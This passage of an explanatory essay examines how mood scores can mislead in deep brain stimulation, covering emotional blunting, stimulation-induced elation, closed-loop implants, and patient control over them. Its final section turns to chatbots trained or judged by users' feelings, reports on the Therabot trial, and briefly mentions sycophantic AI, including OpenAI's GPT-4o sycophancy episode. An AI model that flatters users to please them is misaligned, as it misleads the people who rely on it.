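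The opposite mistake could be dangerous, because a doctor who reassures every unhappy patient that bad moods are part of recovery will eventually reassure someone who is relapsing. Another team saw depression return in some patients at about the same stage, and one attempted suicide.

The rough patch also shows that a depression score can get worse because feeling has returned. Suppose a woman scores 16 on the MADRS after eight weeks of stimulation, with 5 of those points for inability to feel. By week 12 she can feel again, and that item drops to 1. But she now argues with her husband, worries about finding a job and cries about the years she has lost, which adds 7 points for sadness, tension and poor sleep and brings her total to 19. A rule that changed the treatment whenever the score rose would disrupt hers just as her feelings were returning. With SSRIs, numbness could lower the score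 and be mistaken for recovery.

Crowell and colleagues suggest that the rough patch may have hidden real benefits in the controlled trials. The timing fits the 16-week trial of the ventral capsule and striatum, but the Emory team had observed the rough patch at a different target. The cingulate trial used the same target as the Emory team but compared the groups at six months, when the rough patch should have been over. The explanation works for the cingulate trial only if changes to the settings before then disrupted patients' recovery.

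### Numbness that stayed and changes that families noticed

Some evidence suggests that DBS doesn't always restore feeling. In an early study of accumbens stimulation, which Roet and colleagues describe, patients showed no significant improvement on the depression-scale items "inability to feel", "apparent sadness" and "work and activities". This is surprising because researchers chose the accumbens for its role in reward. But early DBS studies were very small and could easily have missed a real improvement. At most, the result suggests that accumbens stimulation left some patients as numb as before.

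Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2023), in *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, asked whether DBS changes people in ways that rating scales don't cover. They interviewed six patients in Australia and five caregivers before surgery, and all but one patient again about nine months after stimulation began. Stimulation targeted the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small brain structure involved in stress and fear. Patients who benefited felt more like the people they had been before they became ill. One said "little sparks" of her outgoing self were coming back, and another felt he was the man he had been 20 years earlier.

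Families had to adjust to these changes. The wife of the man who felt like his old self agreed that he was more like the person she remembered, but found him "a little bit more self-centred", which she attributed to his long illness. Another patient felt much better but still took her anger out on her husband. A third had manic episodes while trying out her device's settings, and told her caregiver that she hadn't felt like herself. Anger, self-absorption and mania are real problems, but they are not signs of blunting. Caregivers' accounts are useful because someone who has lost interest in other people may not notice the loss.

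### Apathy after stimulation for Parkinson's disease

In Parkinson's disease, doctors have reported apathy after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. This apathy sounds more like the effect some patients report on SSRIs. However, doctors often reduce the dose of dopamine medication when stimulation improves a patient's movement. The lower dose may cause the apathy, because dopamine also supports motivation. The disease itself can also reduce motivation as it progresses.

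*Mood Response to Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* separated the effect of the current from that of the drugs. Twenty-four patients in St Louis went without their Parkinson's medication overnight. The next day, researchers tested them with both stimulators off, only the left on, only the right on, and both on. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew which setting was in use. With both on, patients on average reported better mood, less anxiety and less apathy than with both off, so in the short term the current reduced apathy rather than causing it.

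The researchers measured apathy by having patients mark how they felt at that moment on a single line from "motivated" to "apathetic". They waited at least 42 minutes after each change of setting, which is long enough to detect a quick effect but not one that builds up over months. Patients whose movement improved more tended to report a larger drop in apathy, perhaps because it is easier to feel motivated when you can move as you want. Apathy after surgery is therefore weak evidence that stimulation blunts people, and it was observed in patients with a different disease who were stimulated at a different target.

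### Magnetic stimulation and electroconvulsive therapy

Little is known about blunting after the two main forms of brain stimulation that don't require surgery. Electroconvulsive therapy passes a current through the scalp to cause a brief seizure. Two caregivers in Thomson and colleagues' study talked about this therapy before the DBS operation. One said the patient had ended up "pretty much like a zombie", and the other said it didn't really lift the patient's mood and left her "just existing". They may have been describing an effect of the treatment, but severe depression or the memory loss that often follows the seizures could look much the same. Repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation uses magnetic pulses from a coil held near the head. Findings on DBS and SSRIs can't show how it affects feeling, because it reaches different parts of the brain in a different way.

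### Whether DBS belongs with the SSRIs

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) for depression doesn't belong with SSRIs as an example of emotional blunting. Some patients stay numb, but there is no good evidence that stimulation makes people more numb, and those who improve often describe feeling more of everything. The evidence for restored feeling is weak because it comes mostly from small groups without a sham comparison. It supports the claim that DBS can relieve depression without blunting feeling more strongly than the claim that it usually restores feeling.

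The comparison with SSRIs is also uneven, because many of the Oxford patients noticed their flatness only as they recovered. To find a similar problem with DBS, researchers would need to give the ODQ to people who have been well on stimulation for years. They could then use a blinded on-off test like the Dutch one to check whether the current was responsible. If the current was flattening patients' feelings, their general reduction scores should improve in the first days after it was switched off, before their depression had time to return.

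## Stimulation turned up until the patient feels happy

Elation can improve a mood score just as numbness can. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) includes a video of stimulation raising the mood of a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. Surgeons had put electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus on both sides of his brain to treat his tremor and stiffness. He had already become impulsive twice after a clinician switched on a contact low on the left electrode. The second time, he couldn't stop laughing and kicked out during a walking test, but denied feeling euphoric. Lowering the current calmed him in the clinic, but he later grabbed a waitress. He said he was doing things he both wanted and didn't want to do.

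A local neurologist switched that contact off, and the impulsiveness stopped. Two weeks later, the man returned to the clinic so the team could film him while they changed the settings. They tracked his mood with the Immediate Mood Scaler, a self-report questionnaire on which higher scores mean a more negative mood. He also rated his excitement from 0 to 10.

| Setting | Mood score (lower is better) | Excitement | Behaviour |
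|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 51 | 2–3 | Calm |
| More current on the right | 43 | 3–4 | Little change |
| Low left contact switched on as well | −4 | 5 | Ecstatic, paced about, squatted in a corner, grabbed an examiner's leg |
| Less current on the right | −3 | 4 | No change |
| Usual settings again | 46 | 3 | Relatively calm |

His mood score improved by 47 points when his behaviour became alarming. On this questionnaire a lower score always counts as a better mood, so no score can be too low. His answers may well have been accurate, since he did feel ecstatic, but they described his feelings, not his behaviour towards other people. The excitement rating was hardly more useful, because it only reached the middle of the scale. A clinician who chose among these settings by mood score alone would have picked the one that made him grab the examiner. The man was so distressed that the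 team decided against further tests, but his score of −4 did not reflect that distress.

The electrodes were in the right place, but current from the low left contact spread further into a part of the nucleus involved in emotion. A similar spread on the right had little effect on his mood, so location can't fully explain the change. Coutinho and colleagues estimate that roughly 4 to 15% of patients with Parkinson's disease have elevated mood after this operation.

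Cyron (2016), a neurosurgeon, suspects in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders* that doctors underestimate how often hypomania occurs. He points out that it can look like improvement on the Beck inventory and on quality-of-life scales. The patient and surgeon may both be pleased while reckless behaviour dismays the family. This is one surgeon's opinion, based largely on his own patients, but it's plausible. An elated man will probably deny feeling sad, guilty or hopeless, which could make his Beck score low enough to count as remission.

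### A patient who asked for more

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an excerpt from a 2018 book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a man who asked his doctor to make him happy, which nobody had been trying to do in the Parkinson's case. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik discussed the man's case with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins in a 2012 paper, "How Happy Is Too Happy?". The man was 33 and had severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have frightening thoughts they can't get rid of and feel driven to repeat rituals such as washing their hands. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had already eased his symptoms.

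When the patient came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt, his well-being was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts, his well-being reached 10, his anxiety disappeared, and he said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts, he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They agreed on 3 volts, which kept both at roughly normal levels and used less of the battery. The next day, the patient asked for a higher voltage because he wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, although 4 volts had produced the best ratings for well-being and anxiety.

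Synofzik told him that a permanently high mood might not be healthy, because people need room for their mood to rise and fall and for good events to feel good. Someone who is at 10 all day can't become any happier when a friend visits. This concern is reasonable, but nobody knows whether it would have applied to this man, because he spent only a short time at 4 volts.

The three authors also argued that doctors don't have to go beyond established therapeutic levels just because a patient asks, and that patients don't set their own pacemakers. Frank objects that few people understand heart rhythms, whereas everyone is an expert on their own mood. People usually are, but the Parkinson's patient denied being euphoric while he was laughing uncontrollably, so they may lose this expertise just when the current is too high.

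Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins did not think it was necessarily unethical to use stimulation to make people happier. They objected that there was no evidence of a benefit and that the treatment was very expensive, at about $20,000 for the device and another $50,000 to $100,000 for surgery and hospital care. These are good reasons not to operate on healthy people. The cost is a much weaker reason to refuse a man who already had the implant, since a higher voltage would mainly have drained his battery faster.

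Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses a similar request from a young Dutch woman with OCD. At one setting her compulsions were no better, but she suddenly felt very happy and begged her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, not to change the setting. He told her his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off.

Schermer doesn't think this argument settles the matter, because it depends on what counts as health. If health is normal functioning, cheering up a patient whose illness hasn't changed isn't medicine. But some philosophers define health as being able to achieve one's most important goals, and happiness could be one of those. Doctors already do some things that aren't strictly medical, such as prescribing beta blockers for stage fright. Schermer gives more weight to other considerations. Doctors' time and skills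 are scarce, and doctors aren't trained to judge what makes a life go well. Theories of well-being disagree about whether feeling good is the same as being better off. And a patient who asks for a setting while under its influence may not be choosing freely.

That last concern applies more to the Dutch woman, who asked while the stimulation was making her happy, than to the man in Tübingen, who asked at 3 volts, when he felt fine but not elated. His memory of 4 volts may still have influenced him. Even so, there was a fairly strong case for granting his request, at least as a short trial at a slightly higher setting, with someone close to him reporting on how he behaved. Doctors could have reversed the change at any time. Refusing also had a drawback, because he soon stopped coming to check-ups and the team could no longer monitor him at any setting.

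### What patients with OCD said about feeling elated

Denys later helped with an interview study that makes his decision look less clear-cut. For *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015), De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 patients in Amsterdam who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. Seven had gone through hypomanic phases lasting about two days, usually after an increase in voltage. Most enjoyed these phases and wished they had gone on longer, though two found their energy and high spirits a bit too much. The researchers chose patients for their varied experiences, so seven out of 18 is not an estimate of how common elation is.

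Some patients became both happier and more careless. One patient in de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2013), *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD*, described growing happier, less anxious and "somewhat more indifferent" when the current came on. For someone who has spent hours every day worrying about germs, caring less may be what the treatment should achieve. Most patients in the 2015 study, 14 of the 18, also became more interested in the world around them, which is the opposite of blunting. But several cared less about other people's troubles, and one woman regretted losing interest in people and things that used to matter to her. Her account sounds more like those of the Oxford patients on SSRIs. A mood score couldn't distinguish her loss of interest from the indifference that lets someone ignore a coffee stain.

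At one stimulation setting, another patient's mood had improved and they had started singing while they washed, but they were still using boiling water. De Haan and colleagues think it's wrong for treatment to make people feel better about a situation that hasn't improved.

Judging a setting only by its effect on OCD symptoms can also mislead. Some patients whose scores on the standard OCD scale had hardly changed said their lives had become much more bearable, and one said the treatment had saved their life. Cutting compulsions from 16 hours a day to 9 doesn't change the score on that scale. When the device was off, some patients whose compulsions hadn't improved felt even worse than before treatment. Denys was right that the young woman's happiness didn't show that her OCD had improved, but she may still have benefited from the treatment even though her compulsions were unchanged.

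Partners tended to be less enthusiastic than patients about the changes. Patients were glad they could finally say what they thought, while their partners worried about lost manners and strained friendships. Three patients had become more aggressive, mainly in traffic, and some realised this only when others told them. De Haan and colleagues ask what a therapist should do about a patient who is perfectly happy and wants more voltage, but is losing their partner and contact with their children.

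### Wanting more current and enjoying it

Patients who keep asking for more current may not be enjoying it more. Helen Mayberg, who pioneered cingulate stimulation for depression, told Frank that doctors who stimulate the reward system will end up with patients who demand more and more. Schlaepfer disagreed. He said he had never seen hypomania in patients with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, and that at worst, too much current made them feel as if they had drunk too much coffee.

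Mayberg's concern has a long history. In the 1960s, a group led by the psychiatrist Robert Heath at Tulane University let patients stimulate their own brains. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes a 1963 experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. He could press a lever or button to stimulate one of them, and the researchers kept changing which one. They took the idea from studies of rats, monkeys and other animals, in which stimulating "rewarding" or "aversive" places in the brain changed behaviour predictably.

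Heath's best-known subject was patient B-19, a depressed 24-year-old whom he was also trying to "cure" of being gay. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 stimulated himself about 1,500 times in a three-hour session. He protested vigorously when the session ended. Heath reported that the current gave him feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth. In the BBC's *The science of addiction*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge says the stimulation made B-19 intensely sexually aroused.

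The button presses show that B-19 wanted more stimulation, but not how much he liked it. Each press may have been very enjoyable, or it may mainly have made him want the next one. Here, *liking* means the pleasure itself, and *wanting* means the pull towards getting something. Researchers can measure them separately in rats, using facial reactions to a sweet taste for liking and the amount eaten for wanting. Raising dopamine in part of the accumbens makes rats eat more without making them like the taste more.

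*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* argues that liking depends on a small, fragile brain circuit and wanting on a much larger, more robust one. If so, stimulation is more likely to create desire than pleasure. *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* concludes that the famous "pleasure" electrodes probably produced little true pleasure and perhaps only wanting. That is a plausible reading of B-19's behaviour, but it conflicts with Heath's report that B-19 felt pleasure. Heath's report isn't very reliable, though, because he was judging his own treatment.

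Frank summarises a case published in 1986 that is harder to interpret as wanting alone. A middle-aged American woman had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She could control the current herself and found it erotic, especially near full power. Over two years, she came to spend whole days stimulating herself. She lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. The stimulation disturbed her heart rhythm several times, but she kept going until her family pressed her to get help.

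She seems to have enjoyed the stimulation, at least at first, but enjoyment alone doesn't easily explain why she continued while it was ruining her life. The man in Tübingen, by contrast, said 4 volts felt wonderful, found 5 volts too much, and asked only to be a little happier. That looks more like liking the stimulation than a runaway desire for it. A doctor who gets such a request can ask how the higher setting feels after a few hours, whether the patient is content to stay there, and what else the patient still wants to do.

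### What doctors look at besides mood

When doctors set up an implant for OCD, they try each contact and watch for signs of sudden happiness, such as a smile or laughter, mainly as a clue that the contact is useful. In the case described in *What's in a "smile?"*, stimulation produced a one-sided smile along with euphoria, and researchers measured the smile from changes in the light reflected by the patient's face on video. But stimulation can also cause a smile by acting directly on the circuits that move the face. Beydler, Katzell and colleagues (2023), in *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder*, say that nobody yet knows how well these reactions predict recovery.

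About two-thirds of contacts produce no noticeable effect on mood or the body. Beydler and colleagues tested all eight contacts in a woman who had lived with OCD since she was 15, raising the current in small steps every minute, and never saw her smile. They did find the levels at which she became nauseated or sweaty, and set a broad field of stimulation just below them. Five months later, she reported 25% fewer OCD symptoms and spent four to five fewer hours a day on compulsions.

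Another clinic then changed her settings, partly to save the battery, and within a month her depression and compulsions were much worse. When Beydler and colleagues moved the settings back towards the earlier ones, her suicidal thoughts disappeared and her depression eased, but her OCD didn't improve. A doctor who asked only about her mood might have thought the old settings were working again.

For Parkinson's disease, doctors can check tremor, stiffness and walking directly, and avoid contacts that have caused elation before. They can also lower the dose of dopamine medication, which can itself cause impulsive behaviour. Cyron wants them to use better scales for judgement and social behaviour, and to ask families as well as patients. The man in the video had improved in the clinic when his doctors first reduced the current, and he grabbed the waitress only later, at the restaurant.

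## Implants that adjust stimulation to a brain signal of mood

A closed-loop device adjusts its own current, without waiting for a clinician to change the setting. Building one for depression takes four steps:

1. Researchers record a patient's brain activity while the patient rates their mood many times.
2. They train a classifier, a program that learns which patterns of activity go with bad ratings.
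3. They choose a threshold, the level at which the signal counts as a bad state.
4. The implant keeps measuring the signal and stimulates whenever it crosses the threshold.

The device delivers each burst of current without a doctor seeing the patient first. Its target is the brain signal, which is a proxy for the mood ratings, and the ratings are a proxy for how the patient feels.

### Ten days of mapping

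The first closed-loop treatment for depression began with a search for the right place to stimulate. *State-dependent responses to intracranial brain stimulation in a patient with depression* (Scangos, Makhoul and colleagues, 2021) describes a 36-year-old woman treated at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Her latest episode had lasted four years, and anhedonia was one of her main symptoms. Four antidepressants, electroconvulsive therapy and magnetic stimulation had not helped enough. Surgeons put ten temporary electrodes into her brain, and for ten days the researchers stimulated one site after another, usually for about 90 seconds, without telling her which.

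Stimulating the ventral capsule and striatum gave her "tingles of pleasure". Slow pulses to the orbitofrontal cortex gave her a calm pleasure that she compared to reading a good book. Stimulating other sites was unpleasant. Neuroskeptic (2021), in *Brain Stimulation's Complex Emotional Effects*, quotes her describing "doom and gloom" during stimulation of her right amygdala. Stimulation of the right orbitofrontal cortex once made her apathetic, and she said that "a lot of idiots must live like this". So stimulation can cause apathy, at least briefly and at a site nobody would choose for treatment. A scale that measured only sadness could easily have missed this apathy.

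The effect also depended on her state at the time. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex calmed her when she was alert or keyed up, but made her drowsy and lowered her mood when she was already sluggish. The energising sites had the opposite pattern. This is a good argument for closed-loop stimulation, since a constant current that helps a patient in the morning might make her feel worse in the afternoon.

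### Automatic bursts for one patient

Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021) report in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* that the woman completed 335 symptom ratings during the ten days of mapping. She also recalled events from her life, watched films and used social media, so that her mood would vary enough to study. The researchers divided her ratings into a better and a worse state and trained classifiers on 35 recordings of 15 minutes each. Gamma activity, a fast electrical rhythm, was higher in her amygdala when she felt worse. A classifier using this activity identified her state correctly 77% of the time in recordings that had not been used to train it.

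Surgeons then implanted a device designed for epilepsy, with one lead in the right amygdala to record and another in the right ventral capsule and striatum to stimulate. When gamma activity crossed the threshold within a two-second window, the device delivered six seconds of current, too weak for her to notice. The researchers limited it to 300 bursts a day, a total of 30 minutes, because stimulation in the evening disturbed her sleep.

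Her MADRS score fell from 33 before treatment to 14 after twelve days, and she was in remission after several months. Her score on a six-item version of the Hamilton scale fell from 12 to 1 overnight. Surgery and attention alone probably don't explain this, because she was still severely depressed after more than two months with the implant, which had mostly just been recording. But she was only one patient, the clinicians sometimes knew which stimulation she was getting, and there was no sham period to compare with the closed-loop treatment.

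It is also unclear how much linking stimulation to the brain signal contributed to her recovery. The device reached its daily limit on 81% of days, on average at 7:40 in the evening. The count restarted at 7:00 in the morning, so on those days she received a burst about every two and a half minutes until the limit was reached. A timer could have given her nearly the same amount of stimulation. Days with worse mood tended to have more detections, so the signal carried some information about her mood, but she might have recovered just as well if stimulation had not depended on it.

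*Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes an ongoing UCSF trial that should help settle this. Patients go through three conditions in random order without knowing which they are in. Two of these are closed-loop stimulation and intermittent stimulation on a fixed schedule. If patients do equally well on both, the good result came from the site and the amount of current, and the brain signal added little.

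### A slower signal of recovery

Other researchers want a signal that shows whether someone is ill, not how they feel at the moment. In *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (2023), Alagapan, Choi and colleagues gave ten patients constant stimulation of the subcallosal cingulate through implants that could also record brain activity. After 24 weeks, nine had responded and seven were in remission, though there was no control group. Six patients had usable recordings. Five of them had recovered in the typical way, and the researchers trained a classifier on their recordings to distinguish the first four weeks of treatment, when they were still ill, from the last four, when they were stably better.

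The team measured accuracy as the chance that the classifier would give a higher illness score to a randomly chosen recording made during illness than to one made when the patient was well. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The classifier scored 0.87 on patients it had not been trained on. The team then reduced the patterns it used to a single number and compared that number with Hamilton scores from the weeks in between, which gave a result of 0.94.

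In the training data, the ill weeks were always early and the well weeks always late, so anything that changes steadily after surgery, such as the brain's adjustment to the current, could also separate the two. The sixth patient is therefore the most useful test. This patient started the stimulation phase in remission and later relapsed, and the researchers had kept the patient's recordings out of the training. The signal also moved from well to ill, five weeks before the Hamilton scores showed a relapse.

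In another patient, the signal indicated recovery at week 13, but her Hamilton score didn't do so until week 20. Her anxiety had increased while her depressed mood stayed the same. Her psychiatrist noted her fears of losing her depression and having to face "feelings of loneliness and emptiness". Alagapan and colleagues think the signal had correctly distinguished between recovery and another kind of distress. Making this distinction would help doctors recognise the "rough patch" that many Emory patients go through.

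Both readings are plausible, but the researchers made them afterwards, and in both the signal was right and the scale was late or misleading. At the time, a doctor couldn't have told five weeks of early warning from a false alarm. The signal also tended to improve in the week after a voltage increase, although Hamilton scores didn't change consistently. The signal may show recovery before symptoms improve, or it may partly reflect the current itself. In the second case, a doctor could improve the signal by raising the voltage without making the patient better.

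The signal might also not detect blunting. The researchers labelled weeks as ill or well by Hamilton score, so a numb patient with a low score would have counted as recovered in the training data.

### Rating faces instead of feelings

The two brain signals are trained on depression ratings. Cui, Mocchi and colleagues (2025), in *Affective bias predicts changes in depression during deep brain stimulation therapy*, tested a measure that doesn't require patients to report how they feel. In the affective bias task, people look at faces ranging from very sad to very happy and mark on a slider how happy or sad each one looks. Depressed people tend to see faces as sadder than others do. The researchers subtracted the average ratings of 86 people without depression from those of ten patients with implants, so a negative result meant a patient saw the faces as sadder than normal.

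The patients had a negative bias before stimulation, and it had almost gone by the end. The change came from their ratings of happy faces, while their ratings of sad faces stayed about the same. When the team predicted each patient's Hamilton scores from the other nine patients' data, the predictions explained a little under half of the variation on average. But there was no sham group, and the before-and-after test treated hundreds of ratings from ten people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

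The task could be useful for studying blunting because it measures responses to pleasant and unpleasant emotion separately. Suppose a blunted woman sees happy faces as 0.1 less happy than normal and sad faces as 0.1 less sad. The errors cancel, so her total bias is zero, the same as a healthy person's, but her separate scores would show both errors. But nobody has shown that blunted people see faces this way, and someone can recognise a smile without feeling anything.

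Cui and colleagues hope the task can show within minutes whether a new setting works. It didn't in this study, since patients' ratings had not changed 15 minutes after the current was switched off. The effects of cingulate stimulation may last longer than that. For now, the task is better suited to tracking recovery over months than to controlling a device.

### Newer closed-loop studies

Closed-loop treatment in psychiatry is at a very early stage. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, a 2025 review, found five studies of one to five patients each, only one of them on depression. UCSF is running a feasibility trial in bipolar depression, *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression*. Its investigators will need to watch closely for elation, because people with bipolar disorder are prone to mania.

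Researchers at Zhejiang University in China presented a system called DeepAxtiv in November 2026. Zou (2026), in *治疗难治性抑郁症，浙大脑机接口研究团队有了新突破*, explains that the system chooses a target for each patient, converts brain activity into a measure of symptoms and uses this measure to adjust the stimulation. All six patients responded and five reached remission, and effects appeared after one to eight weeks. But Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) notes that the study had no control group and no published paper. The team leader founded the company that plans to start registration trials in 2027.

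*Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a possible signal from a larger group, 26 patients with electrodes in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis and the nucleus accumbens. Theta activity, a slow rhythm, was related to both their depression and passing anxiety, and stimulation reduced this activity. Researchers are exploring it as a trigger for closed-loop devices. Because the signal rises with both, it might be useful for treating anxiety, but it would be a poor guide to whether a nervous patient is relapsing or is temporarily anxious about something like exam results.

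### A device at a funeral

*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by Schönau and colleagues about Cora, a woman whose implant treats her depression automatically. Cora goes to a funeral, where it is normal to feel sad. The case raises the question of how the device could distinguish this sadness from depression.

Suppose Cora has the kind of device used at UCSF. The coffin comes in and she thinks about her friend. Gamma activity in her amygdala crosses the threshold, and the device delivers six seconds of current that she doesn't notice. It stimulates again a few minutes later. In the mapping tests, the effects of stimulation could last up to 40 minutes, so Cora may feel fairly cheerful by the end of the service and not know why.

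The device would be working as designed. It was trained on mood ratings, which didn't record whether there was a good reason to be sad, so a sad memory could get the same rating as a bad morning with no cause. A classifier that detected sadness more accurately would make things worse, because it would stimulate Cora more reliably at the funeral. In UCSF's *Treating Severe Depression with On-Demand Brain Stimulation*, Scangos says the idea is to treat symptoms "in the moment, as they arise". A device built to do that will also respond to moments of grief, unless something other than the mood signal prevents it.

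A slow signal of illness is much less likely to cause this error. Alagapan and colleagues' signal gives one estimate a week, and a psychiatrist decides what to do about it. One sad afternoon should hardly matter, but they didn't study moment-to-moment distress, so this is untested.

Averaging a fast signal over a longer period can keep the device from reacting to one sad day, but not to weeks of grief. Suppose Cora's signal is above the threshold 30% of the time in an ordinary week, and the device increases the current when the weekly average passes 50%. If the figure is 90% on the day of the funeral, the average rises only to about 39%, and the current stays the same. But if she mourns for two weeks and the figure stays at 60%, the device increases the current. To avoid this, researchers would have to train the device to distinguish depression from long periods of ordinary sadness.

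That may be hard. Richter points out that researchers struggle to tell clinical depression from normal sadness in the brain, and that psychiatrists also disagree about the distinction. Until 2013, the American diagnostic manual excluded bereaved people from a diagnosis of major depression.

Cora is fictional, and none of these studies reports a patient whose device took away grief. There are also reasons to think a device might not do so. Lance, one of the Emory patients, had constant stimulation and still wept when his son left. The current at UCSF was weak, and raising a patient's energy may leave their grief intact. A closed-loop device is more worrying than constant stimulation because it adds current when the patient is sad. Researchers could test whether it dulls sadness by showing patients sad films, without telling them whether the loop is on or off, and asking how they felt. This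 would not be difficult to arrange, since UCSF's patient watched films during the mapping.

### Leaving the patient in control

If sadness at a funeral is worth keeping, perhaps because it is part of caring about the person who died, Cora needs a way to keep it. Richter suggests an off switch for certain situations. Cora could use it before the service, but not before a phone call with unexpected bad news. She would also have to switch the device back on, which could be difficult if her depression returned first. A pause that ended automatically after a few hours would avoid that problem.

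Richter also suggests that the device ask before it stimulates, but he admits that this is impractical several times a day. With UCSF's settings, Cora would get a question every two and a half minutes. The researchers there chose bursts too weak for their patient to notice so that the stimulation wouldn't interrupt her day. But a patient can't object to a burst she doesn't know about. A record on her phone would at least let her see that her mood had improved just after a burst.

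Richter thinks an epilepsy implant should act automatically when there is no time to decide, and that patients should be able to override it when there is time. A seizure can begin within seconds, but sadness rarely requires treatment that fast. The argument for automatic action is therefore weaker in depression, except perhaps in a sudden suicidal crisis.

Designers could also limit how quickly stimulation changes and leave larger adjustments to the patient and doctor. UCSF's limit of 300 bursts a day doesn't do this, since the device could still deliver many of them during a single funeral service. A limit on speed would protect Cora at the funeral, but it would also delay relief on a day when her mood collapsed for no reason.

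Richter doubts the seemingly more direct solution of giving the device information about the patient's situation, because any such information is incomplete. He compares it to a smart home that calls an ambulance because it mistakes grandchildren jumping around for an elderly person's fall. A calendar could show that Cora was at a funeral, but not whether she was mourning or relapsing. The device would also need access to more of her private life. Lavazza (2018), in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, argues that nobody should read, share or alter a person's mental states or brain data without consent, and wants implants to detect and block attempts to do so. Cora consented to treatment for depression, but it is doubtful whether that covers her grief.

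Richter proposes dividing control according to what is at stake. A device may choose the means to a goal the patient has accepted, as a driver-assistance system does. It may also set priorities among goals, but only if the patient can understand, question and interrupt what it does. Moral decisions stay with people. This division is sensible but hard to apply to mood, because choosing when to stimulate looks like a choice of means but can easily become a choice of ends. Cora wanted only to be free of depression, but a device that responds to all sadness in effect changes the goal to reducing sadness.

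Most evidence about what patients fear comes from ordinary implants. Richter quotes people with Parkinson's disease who said after surgery that they felt "like a robot" or "like an electric doll". Others see themselves as active operators of their devices and value the abilities they have regained. These accounts don't show how people would feel about a device that responds to their mood, and some might prefer not to think about such a device. Patients who have more control also have more responsibility, which could be a burden for someone who is already exhausted.

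An override also depends on the judgement of someone whose mood the device may have just changed. Richter discusses a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became manic whenever his stimulator was on, and doctors considered him unable to consent in that state. For such cases, Richter suggests that patients write instructions in advance, although he thinks removing an implant just because someone's personality had changed would be too intrusive. Less drastic instructions could help Cora too. While she is well, she could write down that she wants to grieve when someone close to her dies, and name a friend who may pause the device if she doesn't think of it herself.

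## AI systems trained or judged by how users feel

The implant at UCSF learned from one woman's mood ratings, while a popular chatbot can learn from the reactions of far more people. In April 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The effect of a bad measure of feeling depends on how people use it. In a clinical trial of a chatbot, feelings are the outcome, so a questionnaire that misses numbness leads researchers to the wrong conclusion but doesn't change the chatbot. When a company uses feelings as a product metric to decide which version of a chatbot to keep, a bad measure can lead it to keep the wrong one. When feelings are a training signal, they change the chatbot itself, because training makes it more likely to repeat whatever pleased users.

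### A therapy chatbot against a waiting list

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report the trial in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list. Therabot users got a daily prompt for four weeks and could keep using it without prompts for another four.

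In all three groups, symptoms had fallen significantly more in people given Therabot than in those on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks. Users spent about six hours on it in the first four weeks. They rated their working relationship with it about as highly as outpatients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people on it get no attention and know they are missing the treatment. Some of the benefit could have come from doing something about the problem every day. Staff also intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate answers. The trial tested a chatbot supervised by staff, so the results may not hold for an app that people use alone. Heinz and colleagues want future trials to use an active comparison, including in-person therapy.

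The trial's other outcomes were participants' working relationship with Therabot, how much they used it and how satisfied they were. None of these would show whether someone's pleasant feelings had returned along with the relief, so the trial can't show whether Therabot blunted anyone. Participants rated their satisfaction 5.3 out of 7 on average, but many of the Oxford patients had also been glad of their SSRI at first.

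Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes the trial's researchers warning that companion chatbots can be highly engaging, although nobody has trained or evaluated them to treat clinical symptoms. Many people confide in such chatbots anyway. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults used chatbots for personal support.

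### Time spent and cheerful messages

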